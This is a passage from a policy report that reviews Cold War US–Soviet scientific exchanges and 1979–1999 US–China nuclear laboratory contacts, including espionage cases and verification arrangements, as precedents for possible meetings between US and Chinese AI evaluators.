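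On the American side, the State Department sent each proposed visit to other agencies for comment. An intelligence committee, later known as COMEX, combined their views into a single estimate of what each country would gain, and the department then accepted the visit, refused it or trimmed the itinerary. COMEX formally reviewed about 7% of the programmes it screened. It thought that about a third of those, or roughly 2% of all the programmes it screened, posed significant problems, and that perhaps half of those it reviewed raised some concern. Even then, the government usually changed the topic or the itinerary and let the visit go ahead.

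The reviewers were most useful when they looked at several requests together. In 1962, for example, Soviet institutions asked to send two scientists to New York University's computing centre, a student to a computer conference in Los Angeles, and a researcher to the University of Illinois. A visiting education delegation wanted to add an IBM site to its tour, and the Soviet embassy approached IBM directly about it. An economist with a record of involvement with Soviet intelligence proposed a long tour of places that used computers for economic planning.

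Each request might have looked harmless alone. But Moscow had just refused to include automation specialists in the new exchange agreement, and the reviewers concluded that it was trying to get the same information by another route. The department held up or refused four of the requests and cut the economist's tour to a few university computer centres that did unclassified work. McGrath, who described the case in the CIA journal article *The Scientific and Cultural Exchange*, conceded that one success did not prove the reviewers caught every such attempt. The requests also showed Washington the subjects in which Moscow felt it was behind.

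### The charge that visitors collected to order

McGrath was answering a colleague, Wylie, who wanted most visits in weapons-related fields stopped. Wylie built his case in *Unfair Exchange* around Yuri Popov, a laser physicist from Moscow's Lebedev Institute who toured leading American laboratories in 1962. Popov told his hosts he was fascinated by an American device that could burn through six razor blades. He read everything he could find on lasers and asked where he could buy American ruby crystals. Wylie concluded that Americans must assume every visiting Soviet scientist was an agent, briefed in advance and debriefed at home by officers with "the full coercive power of the Soviet state".

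A keen physicist on a research trip would also have done almost everything Popov did. He came from one of the world's best laser laboratories, and two of its senior scientists shared the Nobel Prize in 1964. His hosts might have learned something from him, although one found it hard to get him to talk.

Wylie had a stronger argument against people who said that Soviet scientists could read it all in American journals anyway. He thought a visit helped the scientists use the journals. Coriden had seen signs of this. Some Western methods were already in publications that Moscow collected, but Soviet specialists seemed to accept them only after seeing them in use. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* later argued that first-hand contact was valuable because there were so many American journals that Soviet readers could not easily tell which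 lines of research were most promising.

This matters because the case for meeting Chinese AI evaluators rests largely on how much is already public. If Chinese testers have downloaded five guides to elicitation and an American tells them which one her team uses, she has disclosed nothing secret but may have saved them months. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the share of American know-how that Chinese testers "could get elsewhere" should count only what they would have noticed and believed on their own.

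McGrath accepted much of Wylie's argument. The interagency committee had reported that Moscow might have made a slight net gain from the scientific visits, except in atomic energy. But McGrath also considered the cultural visits and tourism. In four years, 35,000 American tourists had entered the Soviet Union, while 1,200 Soviet tourists had visited the United States. He thought Washington would lose that access if it refused the scientists.

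Twenty years later, the evidence on Soviet tasking was better but still incomplete. Intelligence officials who briefed the National Academies in 1982 said that a small percentage of the several thousand Soviets who came on exchanges each year had some intelligence affiliation. The proportion with intelligence tasks was significantly higher among scientists, and a "substantial number" had come through a programme for graduate students and young faculty.

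### Farewell and the Soviet shopping lists

In 1981 French intelligence gained a source inside the KGB, Vladimir Vetrov, codenamed Farewell. He supplied 4,000 KGB documents on the collection of Western technology, according to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996). President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him that summer. Until then a few US officials had suspected a large Soviet collection effort but could not document it. The KGB had set up Directorate T, its department for scientific collection, in 1970 (Oleson, 2024, *Farewell Dossier*), so the effort grew during the same years the US and Soviet governments were signing science agreements.

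The CIA finished a secret assessment, *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications*, in February 1982, and Congress received a public version that May. In September 1985 the government released a much more detailed update, the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). When Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger presented it, he said, "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union" (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

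According to the update, Soviet weapons designers asked for particular Western documents or machines. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production, compiled these requests into a list with a budget for each item, then assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry, the Academy of Sciences and other bodies. One request from the early 1980s was for an American machine that tested memory chips, and Soviet engineers copied its design when it arrived. From 1976 to 1980, the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests.

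The Soviet intelligence services and their East European partners met roughly 60 to 70% of the requests, and about 90% of those that Moscow judged most significant. The collectors with academic ties, mainly the Academy of Sciences and two state committees, met about 20% of all requests and about 5% of the most significant.

Moscow put 5 to 10% of the satisfied requests, or 175 to 350 over five years, in the most significant group. The academic collectors' 5% share would then be roughly 9 to 18 requests, or two to four a year. The Academy and other organisations helped send about 2,000 people from the Soviet bloc to the United States each year on non-tourist visits. Even if those visitors had satisfied all 9 to 18 requests, that would be about one for every 600 to 1,100 visitors.

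The true rate could be higher, because KGB officers sometimes travelled as members of scientific exchanges, and anything they collected would count as a KGB find. The same problem affects conferences. Moscow had named at least 35 conferences as useful sources, and KGB and military intelligence officers brought home material from several on radar and optics. The Soviets estimated that the material saved about 100 person-years of research. On the other hand, the academic collectors worked all over the world, so some of their finds did not come from visits to America. Soviet managers also had reasons to exaggerate the value of what they received.

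The Pentagon had weaker evidence about individual scientists. It found a rough match between the American universities that interested Moscow and the specialities of the scientists who visited them, but "little data" showing that anyone had told a particular scientist to collect something. It also reported that many of the collectors at Western universities were looking for scientists to recruit as agents, which is the original form of the talent-spotting objection. But it gave no figures. The five Western agents it profiled had worked for arms companies or armed forces, and it did not connect any of them to an exchange.

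### The Corson panel

Pentagon officials were already pressing for limits on what American scientists could tell foreigners, and universities objected. The academies asked Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to lead a panel on the dispute. Six members with high-level security clearances met intelligence officials in May and June 1982 to ask how much the Soviet Union had gained through open science. Their unclassified memorandum is in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It relied on one senior intelligence official's public estimate of how Moscow had acquired militarily useful Western technology:

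| Channel | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| Soviet and East European intelligence services, by open and secret means | About 70% |
| Legal purchases and publications obtained by other Soviet organisations | Most of the remaining 20–30% |
| Direct exchanges between scientists and students | "A very small percentage" |

The cleared members agreed with the estimate but did not measure anything themselves. They described four kinds of abuse by Soviet visitors, from the mildest to the most serious:

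1. working on subjects outside the agreed field;
2. spending unexplained time away, or long hours in the library on unrelated topics;
3. trying to get around travel restrictions;
4. plainly illegal acts, such as making secret drops or trying to examine secure containers.

They called the known cases disturbing but found no evidence of significant consequences. They also thought some intelligence officers were too quick to suspect people. If heavy library use or imperfect devotion to a project were grounds for suspicion, they remarked, most American researchers would be suspects on their own campuses. They were equally critical of scientists who filed reports on their foreign visitors late or not at all, even when a government contract required the reports.

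The panel recognised two limits to this finding. Intelligence agencies had concentrated on espionage and illegal trade and had not looked hard at open scientific contact, so they were less likely to find losses there. The panel looked for losses it could trace to a particular Soviet weapon, so it would have missed a useful idea that a visitor passed to a colleague who used it in a design five years later.

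"A very small percentage" is also a share of the total, and exchanges were a small channel, so, as with the court cases, we cannot infer from it how risky each meeting was.

The panel found that information flowed mostly to the Soviet Union, which it had expected given the American lead in most fields. The imbalance was larger when the visitors were less skilled. Exchanges between senior scientists were considerably more balanced, although Moscow might still have gained some advantage by briefing its delegates beforehand. The panel worried most about the "know-how" that a visitor gained by working on an American project for a long time. By this standard, a two-day meeting of experienced AI testers would look fairly safe, but a Chinese researcher's six-month stay inside an American testing team would not.

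### Four criteria, and the 1985 directive

The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met every one of these criteria:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and science soon becomes an application.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Sharing it would give Moscow a significant military benefit in the near term.
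4. The United States is the only source, or any friendly countries that could also supply it protect it equally well.

For the few subjects that met all four criteria but did not justify secrecy, the panel proposed light restrictions. The government could bar citizens of named countries from a research project it funded, but not from classes or buildings. It could also ask for 60 days to suggest changes to a manuscript, but could not block publication. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", staying ahead by doing better research, to "security by secrecy".

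Capability elicitation clearly meets the first criterion. Eliciting hacking capabilities probably meets the second, and perhaps the third. General elicitation methods don't meet the fourth because Britain publishes its own. The unpublished hijacking attacks might meet it, and so might developers' confidential advice to CAISI. The panel wrote its criteria for universities, but applied to an evaluators' meeting they would allow most of the agenda and rule out a short, identifiable list of subjects.

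Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 on 21 September 1985, three days after Weinberger presented the Pentagon's update. It instructed agencies to leave federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify the work where national security required control. The directive therefore allowed fewer restrictions short of classification than the Corson panel had, apart from those already in law. Later administrations kept it, and it still shapes how US rules treat open research.

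Reagan signed it in the same week as Weinberger's warning, which suggests that his administration did not think the losses described in the update justified restricting ordinary science. At the same time, the administration was tightening export controls and watching Soviet visitors more closely. According to the National Research Council, the FBI's monitoring became more obvious to American hosts in these years, and officials sometimes refused visas even when the hosts argued that their own work was already published and the Soviet work was not.

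### What Americans learned

The academy programme's own review panel, led by the economist Carl Kaysen, reported in December 1977 after surveying more than 100 American participants. According to the National Research Council's account, the panel found substantial scientific benefits but valued less tangible ones more, such as keeping up with Soviet science. It thought Americans had probably taught more than they learned, but expected this to even out. It was not very worried about sensitive technology because the visits concentrated on basic research.

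Judgements by field varied more:

| Field and period | Who gained more | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, to about 1962 | United States | Interagency committee, cited by McGrath |
| Other sciences, to about 1962 | Soviet Union, slightly | The same committee |
| Lasers, 1962 | Soviet Union | Wylie |
| Physical oceanography, 1973–76 | About even | Arthur Maxwell, Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution |
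| Academy exchange as a whole, to 1977 | Soviet Union, with the gap expected to narrow | Kaysen panel |

McGrath attributed the American advantage in atomic energy to careful negotiation of those exchanges. Oceanography did well because the Soviets had resources the Americans could not easily get at home. In letters published by the Congressional Research Service (1977), Maxwell wrote that Soviet oceanography had good theorists and many ships but only moderate instruments. He doubted that the United States could have studied deep ocean currents on the necessary scale without the Soviet oceanographers.

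The Americans caused some of the imbalance elsewhere themselves. More Soviet scientists sailed on American research ships than Americans on Soviet ones, partly because the language barrier deterred Americans from accepting Soviet invitations. A marine biologist at Duke University complained that his delegation had arrived in Moscow in December 1974 without having met beforehand or been told what US policy was. The American side had changed its senior delegate within two years, and nobody was certain who would pay the travel costs. These letter-writers had taken part in the programme and mostly wanted it to continue, so they may have been generous about its results. That makes their complaints about American preparation more believable.

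The cleared members of the Corson panel reported that US participants had also brought home "significant" intelligence on Soviet military technology, but gave no examples. Coriden thought Soviet security officers often hindered Moscow's own attempts to collect technology by refusing to open sites even when doing so would have gained access to American ones.

Political disputes interrupted the programme several times. After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, it expelled several Western exchange participants and postponed academy visits, according to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*. The US academy suspended joint workshops from February 1980 until 1985 over Moscow's treatment of the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. It let individual scientists decide whether to continue their visits. It also exempted a new series of private talks on nuclear arms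 control, which began in January 1982 and continued through the decade's worst years for US–Soviet relations.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

American officials sometimes decided that sharing information with Moscow was safer than keeping it secret. One example is the permissive action link, in effect a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, and it shared the basic design with the Soviet Union because a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. According to Bucknall and colleagues, sharing was possible because both sides saw the benefit and because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

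Some of the sharing took place without meetings. John McNaughton, then the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks on US nuclear weapons in a public speech in December 1962, expecting Soviet officials to read it. Published guides to AI testing similarly give Chinese testers a safety method without a meeting with the people who wrote them.

Washington later hesitated to give the same help to China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND attributed this partly to the lack of earlier contact between specialists. In Pakistan's case, US officials also feared that better locks would encourage the army to keep its weapons closer to readiness, increasing the overall danger.

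Three countries are too few to show that earlier contact made the difference. Engineers had also built later versions of the locks deeper into the warhead, so explaining them properly would have meant explaining more of the weapon. The receiving country also has reasons for caution. Pakistani officials reportedly worried that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. A Chinese laboratory might have the same worry about American testing software, although it could at least read the code if the software were open source.

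### Measuring each other's nuclear explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is the nearest Cold War equivalent of a joint test. A treaty signed in 1974 but not yet ratified limited both countries' underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Washington doubted it could check Soviet compliance with distant seismic sensors alone. In August 1988 Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

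The American method used a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortened indicated the size of the explosion. But a cable that close could also pick up electrical signals from the first instants of the explosion, which might help a specialist work out the bomb's design.

The host therefore kept the bomb sealed in a canister and controlled access to the site. The two governments then wrote detailed protections into the verification rules they agreed in 1990:

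- The host could install a device that blocked the revealing electrical signals while letting the measurement of the shock wave through.
- The visitors had to bring two identical sets of equipment. The host chose which one they would use and could take the other apart to look for hidden sensors.

The visitors could check the size of the explosion without learning how the bomb worked. The experiment helped the two sides make progress on arms control, as Bucknall and colleagues noted, and the 1974 treaty came into force in December 1990.

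American and Chinese testers could borrow the two-set rule. If the Chinese side wanted to run its own hacking test on a model held on American computers, it would supply two copies of its software. The Americans would choose one to run on machines with no outside connection, and let only an agreed score leave the building. They would examine the other copy for code that copied the model's weights or its full answers.

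This would protect the model but not the testing method, because the Americans would have the visitors' software. In 1988 the bomb was the secret, and the two sides could safely show each other how they measured it. In a joint test on a downloadable AI model, everyone already has the model, and the sensitive part is how each side gets the most out of it. To protect that, each side would have to run its test at home and share only its scores, although neither could then explain a disagreement without revealing its method.

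### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

The Soviet exchanges are most useful as a precedent for how a state uses the people it sends. The Soviet government selected its visitors, gave some of them intelligence tasks and debriefed them, and objectors expect the Chinese government to do much the same. American reviewers could still reduce the losses by treating separate requests as parts of one campaign and by changing the agendas of visits more often than they refused them.

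The record is less reassuring about how a state can use what its visitors learn. The Pentagon thought Soviet weapons programmes were reasonably good in basic research but weak in engineering and manufacturing, which is why Soviet collectors wanted so many machines. A physicist's conversation in California could not give Moscow a working chip factory, but a capability-elicitation method can be a few lines of instructions that a Chinese team could try on its own model the same evening. The Corson panel's doubts about whether Moscow could quickly turn open science into weapons therefore do not apply to AI.

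The panel was also judging university scientists. Unlike CAISI's testers, most of them held no secrets, so a physicist who talked too freely to Popov would usually have revealed only his own research.

Another difference makes an AI exchange look safer. Few Soviet scientists could meet Americans outside an official programme, so each visit could matter a great deal. Many Chinese researchers already study and work in the United States, and their colleagues in Beijing can call them. An official exchange would therefore add less to what China knows, except about US government testers, whom those researchers rarely meet.

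Exchanges with Chinese AI evaluators would also involve fewer visitors. COMEX had to screen students, engineers and trade officials as well as leading scientists, and it formally reviewed only one programme in 14. If Beijing sent a dozen testers, reviewers could check each visitor's publications, employers and past questions to Americans before agreeing to an agenda.

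## The record of US–China nuclear laboratory contacts, 1979–1999

In the 1990s the US government allowed its nuclear weapons laboratories to work with the institutes that design China's warheads. These contacts are the nearest precedent for a meeting between CAISI and Chinese testers, because American government specialists with access to secrets met Chinese state counterparts to discuss safety and measurement. The work stopped in 1999 amid a spying scandal, although nobody has shown that the contacts led to any spying.

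### Visits before there was a program

The fullest account is Siegfried Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and did more than anyone to promote the contacts, so he is well informed but not neutral.

In July 1978, six months before the United States and China opened full diplomatic relations, Los Alamos hosted 12 Chinese scientists who were touring American laboratories. One was Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who became the main go-between for the next 16 years. Few people, even in China, knew of his ties to China's nuclear weapons program. A 2022 obituary described his work at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, including his part in a 1984 nuclear test.

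Other visitors besides Yang also had closer ties to China's nuclear weapons program than they appeared to have. Reed's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* describes five "jolly academic tourists" who came to a physics conference in New Mexico in 1989. Within a year or two, their hosts learned that all five were top scientists at the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. A reviewer who checked only job titles would have cleared Yang as a professor, and might clear a Chinese AI tester with similar connections. In 1978 Los Alamos kept every visitor away from classified work, a precaution that didn't depend on knowing Yang's background.

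Americans also visited Chinese sites. In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, to visit Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the test tunnels, asked for pieces of rock and gave them to Los Alamos to analyse. The surrounding rock affects the strength of the seismic waves from an explosion of a given size. His hosts asked many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little. He carried home a Chinese request for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that Washington had described to Moscow. Energy Department officials refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

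In June 1990 five more Americans went to Lop Nur. Two were John Hopkins, who had led the Los Alamos weapons program, and his wife Adele, a plutonium chemist. Los Alamos National Laboratory acknowledges that the other three worked in intelligence, and Hecker says the Chinese knew it. Objectors to the AI exchanges expect China to put intelligence staff in its delegations. The United States did so in 1990, more or less openly, and China still admitted the visitors.

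### What Danny Stillman saw

One of the three was Danny Stillman, head of technical intelligence at Los Alamos. He made nine trips to China in the 1990s, six of them after he retired in 1993, according to *CIA Blocks Book on Chinese Nuclear Weapons* (Aftergood, 2007). *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, counts ten visits between 1990 and 2001. He toured weapons facilities that had been closed to foreigners, talked at length with the scientists there, and briefed American intelligence officers after each trip. The Federation of American Scientists judged that he had learned more about China's nuclear weapons complex than any other American.

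The most concrete gain was that the United States could later estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely, with the help of information about the rock and depth of the Chinese test tunnels (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). The CIA considered what Stillman had learned sensitive. It objected to about 15% of his book manuscript, and in 2007 a federal court upheld its right to block 23 sections. Since Chinese officials had shown him the sites, the agency was presumably trying to hide how much Washington knew or to keep the details from other countries.

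It is less clear why Stillman's hosts let him in. A country with a small arsenal deters better if its rival believes the weapons work, so the hosts may have chosen sites that would impress him. That wouldn't make the rock samples misleading, but it is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions about what he did not see. Similarly, an American delegation in Beijing might meet the best AI testing team and hear nothing about the others.

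The intelligence gain from the laboratory contacts applies only partly to AI. The contacts were the only way to handle rock from Lop Nur, whereas CAISI can already download many Chinese models.

### The laboratory-to-laboratory program

In February 1994 a CAEP delegation visited Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. It also asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused. Prindle, who managed Sandia's part of the work, explained in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) that the State Department asked the Energy Department in July 1994 to set up regular scientific contacts on arms control and nonproliferation. CAEP accepted a formal proposal in 1995.

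Hecker had wanted to start with basic science, to build trust, and move on to the safety of nuclear weapons. The State Department kept the program much narrower. An interagency group approved five subjects, which Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, list:

- protecting, controlling and accounting for nuclear material;
- atmospheric science related to nonproliferation;
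- technology for monitoring nuclear materials and processes;
- technical questions about monitoring a ban on nuclear tests;
- export controls on nuclear technology, added later.

The main project concerned the first subject. Plutonium gives off neutrons by itself, and each fission releases several almost simultaneously. An instrument placed around a sealed can counts the neutrons that arrive together and estimates how much plutonium is inside. If the ledger lists 2.0 kg and the instrument reads 1.7 kg, with a typical error of 0.05 kg, someone has made a mistake or stolen material. Scientists from rival weapons programs could work on such a system safely because neither side needs to know anything about the other's warheads to build or check it.

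In July 1998 the United States and China demonstrated a system for securing and accounting for nuclear material at a civilian institute near Beijing. The Chinese supplied the room, the nuclear material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Scientists from both countries also wrote a bilingual primer on the subject.

The nearest equivalent in AI may be protecting model weights from theft. Neither government wants criminals to steal a dangerous model, and testers could demonstrate locks, alarms and access logs on a dummy file. Capability elicitation is harder to demonstrate safely because the method itself is sensitive.

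### How the program reviewed contacts

Johnston and colleagues include a chapter on the program's controls by Marco Di Capua, a physicist responsible for Chinese affairs in Livermore's arms-control group. He listed seven risks that the organisers recognised from the start, including espionage, illegal technology transfers, and talks on subjects where American agencies had not yet agreed among themselves. Another was that CAEP could use the meetings to identify experts to target, which is the talent-spotting objection. The organisers also worried that a participant might be falsely accused of spying.

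Four layers of control sat on top of the laboratories' ordinary fences and badges:

| Layer | What it did |
|---|---|
| Interagency group (State, Energy, Defense, the arms control agency and the White House) | Approved every topic |
| Steering committee from the three laboratories | Planned the work and supervised participants |
| Counterintelligence officers at each laboratory | Checked visitors' backgrounds, and briefed and debriefed American travellers |
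| US embassy in Beijing | Approved each visit |

American delegations travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and booked their own hotels. All members used English, including those who spoke Chinese. Counterintelligence officers used the experience of earlier travellers to warn them about conversational elicitation. The only classified area Chinese visitors could enter was the director's office, as a matter of protocol.

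These controls were manageable partly because the program was small. At its peak, it paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory, and each country covered its own costs. But Hecker found the bureaucracy "stifling" and thought the controls made Los Alamos lose the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

China also limited the exchanges. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both sides analyse seismic signals from mining blasts, so that monitors would be less likely to mistake them for nuclear tests. CAEP replied that this was outside its work. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared revealing data that outsiders could use to work out the power of past explosions. In October 1994, China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur while CAEP's director was hosting Hecker in Sichuan, and Hecker learned of it only later.

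The Chinese were more forthcoming about export controls. In August 1997, 18 CAEP scientists traveled 28 hours to attend a workshop in Beijing. According to Prindle, the US embassy valued the meeting as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear complex.

No public evidence shows that the program leaked a secret. That is somewhat reassuring, but the program was too small to show that the risk was low. It held five major workshops in its first two years. If each had carried a 10% chance of a damaging leak, there would still have been a 59% chance of no damaging leak at any of them. Investigators could also have missed a leak. The record shows only that careful officials can run such meetings without an obvious disaster.

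### Peter Lee's two talks

The only proven disclosure of classified information to Chinese weapons scientists in conversation took place outside the program. Peter Lee, a Taiwan-born American physicist at Los Alamos, visited Beijing in January 1985. A Chinese weapons scientist came to his hotel room, drew a diagram and told him he only had to nod. Lee answered, and the next day he spent about two hours taking questions from a group of scientists at another hotel. He described classified work on hohlraums, small hollow containers that turn laser light into X-rays to compress fusion fuel. The same physics matters in thermonuclear weapons.

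In May 1997 Lee, by then working for the defence contractor TRW, lectured in Beijing on using radar to detect submarines. He had told TRW the trip was a holiday. His host was the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, the CAEP branch that does theoretical work on warheads and took part in the official program.

Lee confessed to the FBI and pleaded guilty in December 1997 to passing on the laser information and lying about the later trip. Prosecutors did not charge him over the radar lecture, partly because the Navy did not want to discuss the subject in open court. A judge sentenced him to a year in a halfway house, community service and a fine. The Energy Department had declassified much of the hohlraum work in 1993, which made the leak look less serious, but a 1998 department review still concluded that Lee had helped China's weapons program.

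Lee's case is the best evidence for the fear that a scientist will say too much to friendly colleagues. It is weaker evidence against official exchanges, because nobody from the American government was with him. Under the program's rules he would have travelled in a group and faced questions afterwards, but those questions work only if travellers answer honestly, and Lee lied on his form. As in the Xu case, the trouble came through private contacts.

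### The W88 and the case against Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 a Chinese "walk-in", someone who offers information without being recruited, gave the CIA in Taiwan a document containing classified details of the W88, a compact American warhead carried on submarine missiles. Energy Department investigators decided that Los Alamos was the likely source and came to suspect Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born specialist in weapons computer codes who was not related to Peter Lee.

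Lee had attended conferences in Beijing in 1986 and 1988 with his laboratory's approval. On the second trip, two Chinese weapons scientists came to his hotel room and asked about warhead design. He said he had not answered, but he did not report the approach until December 1998. One of the two, Hu Side, came to Los Alamos with the February 1994 delegation and greeted Lee so warmly that staff noticed. The official visit therefore alerted the Americans to a relationship that Lee had not fully reported, which shows that exchanges can also help counterintelligence officers if someone is watching.

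The laboratory fired Lee in March 1999. That December a grand jury charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, for copying weapons codes to an unsecured computer and portable tapes. Nobody charged him with espionage. He spent nine months in solitary confinement while prosecutors argued that releasing him would endanger the country. The case then weakened, in part because an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count and was released, and the judge apologised to him.

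Hecker called Lee's security violations "egregious". One can think both that Lee broke serious rules and that the government treated him badly. Investigators never established who gave China the W88 details. Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence chief at Los Alamos, pointed out that comparable information had gone to hundreds of addresses across the government and its contractors.

Sorting the alleged losses by route leaves little that came through official exchanges:

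| Information | What is established | Route |
|---|---|---|
| W70 neutron bomb design data | US officials believed China obtained it from Livermore, and prosecutors charged nobody | Unresolved |
| Laser fusion, 1985 | Peter Lee pleaded guilty | Private talks during a visit to Beijing |
| Submarine-detecting radar, 1997 | Peter Lee lied about the trip, and prosecutors did not charge him over the content | Lecture on a trip he had called a holiday |
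| W88 details | China had classified information by 1995 | Unknown |
| Weapons codes copied by Wen Ho Lee | He mishandled them, and nobody proved a transfer to China | None shown |
| Official laboratory program, 1995–98 | No known loss | – |

### The Cox report and the damage assessment

The House created a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox, a California Republican, in June 1998 to investigate transfers of missile technology. The committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories that October. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved their report unanimously, and the public version appeared on 25 May 1999. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and would use it in its next generation of weapons.

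*The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the Cox Report's passage on exchanges. The committee thought that visits and conferences let China meet American weapons scientists outside official sessions and target them. It acknowledged that the Energy Department called some of the insights from the exchanges "unique", but said Chinese scientists had misled the Americans about their aims and progress. It also complained that the government had never properly compared the risks with the benefits. Auditors had already criticised the laboratories' checks on foreign visitors.

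Two senior Energy Department officials gave the Senate starkly different evaluations of the damage, and the Cox committee's report relied heavily on the more alarming one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*. Later in the report, in a passage quoted by the Independent Institute, the committee conceded that "so much is unknown" about how far the losses had sped up China's work.

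The intelligence agencies' own damage assessment, reviewed by a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, was more cautious. Its findings, released in April 1999, were that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, and that this had probably helped it concentrate on promising designs. The assessors thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. They could not separate the contributions of espionage, scientific contacts, conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and China's own research.

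The panel asked for a separate assessment of what each side gained from the contacts, noting their possible value for the safety and control of nuclear weapons. It did not conclude that the contacts should stop. Hecker says the government, and Congress in particular, ignored the panel's advice.

### The Stanford critique and the reply

In December 1999 Johnston and colleagues, writing for Stanford University's security centre, argued that the committee got facts wrong and drew unsupported conclusions. They found no evidence in the report that exchanges had passed weapons secrets to China. In their view, the committee said little about the program's purpose or controls and did not clearly distinguish high-energy physics, which is unrelated to weapons, from contacts between weapons scientists. They also argued in their summary that China could hardly field a new generation of warheads from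 stolen information without testing them.

The critics had interests of their own. Di Capua worked at one of the laboratories under criticism, and the volume's editor, Michael May, had once directed it. Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote the nuclear chapter, had spent decades building ties with Chinese physicists. The critics had to work from the public text and accepted that classified evidence might support some of the committee's claims.

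Nicholas Rostow's reply from Cox's office, *The "Panofsky" Critique and the Cox Committee Report*, counted 50 factual errors in the Stanford essays. The committee's defenders could also point to its unanimous vote and to the intelligence agencies' agreement that China had obtained warhead secrets by spying. These points are good answers to anyone who dismissed the whole affair, but they do not show that the laboratory program was to blame, which is the claim that matters for AI exchanges.

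Cox's committee objected that nobody had compared risks with benefits, and Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the committee had not done so either. Both lacked the calculation they wanted, which is the one given earlier for an AI exchange, G + S − L. CAISI could avoid the same gap by writing down, before a first meeting, what it expects to learn and disclose, and checking afterwards.

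### What China learned that was not secret

Hecker thinks Chinese weapons scientists cared less about particular American secrets than about how American laboratories worked. They wanted to know how to attract good scientists, tie experiments to computer models and keep weapons reliable without nuclear tests. CAEP later rebuilt itself on similar lines and opened its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. CAEP also learned a lot from Russian laboratories, open publications and scientists returning from American universities, so nobody can say how much the visits contributed.

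If Hecker is right, knowledge of how to run an institution may stay useful longest, since particular methods go out of date. This complicates the advice, from RAND and others, to steer AI talks towards subjects such as how to run a safety institute. Sharing that knowledge is still a small loss if it results in a Chinese institute that catches dangerous models, but a larger one if the same practices help Chinese developers build better models.

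### What ended in 1999

China stopped the program after the committee's first conclusions came out in January 1999. In February, Chinese agencies told the Americans to wait for a better moment, then repeatedly cancelled meetings. The two sides had been preparing work on detecting nuclear tests, a practice inspection, ways to verify a halt in production of bomb material, and the use of one of the accounting techniques at a Chinese fuel plant.

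When the contacts ended in 1999, Washington lost one of its few sources of information about a Chinese weapons complex it understood poorly. American visitors had met the people who ran the complex and seen how primitive many of its facilities were. They had also formed the impression that Chinese warheads lacked some of the design features that prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began working together in 1992, and Hecker reports that they still do.

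Attempts to restart the program failed over the wording of a letter. Around 2004 General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, wanted it to state that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hu Side explained to Hecker that many Chinese had believed the Cox report, and that it had humiliated the scientists who built China's weapons by suggesting they had stolen them.

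Civilian nuclear cooperation recovered. American laboratories helped to secure radioactive material at 11 facilities near venues for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a joint nuclear security training centre opened in Beijing in 2016. But later restrictions on Chinese visitors made a return to the weapons laboratories even harder. If a CAISI exchange ended in public accusations, companies and universities might similarly stay in contact while the government's testers lost touch with their Chinese counterparts for decades.

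### The glossary

One of the least risky products came from an unofficial channel. The US National Academy of Sciences had met regularly with a Chinese group of arms-control scientists since the 1980s, and in 2008 the two published an English–Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms. The laboratories had drafted a smaller one for nuclear material accounting ten years earlier. To agree on definitions, specialists had to find out where they meant different things by the same term. The published glossary contained no more sensitive information than a good technical dictionary would.

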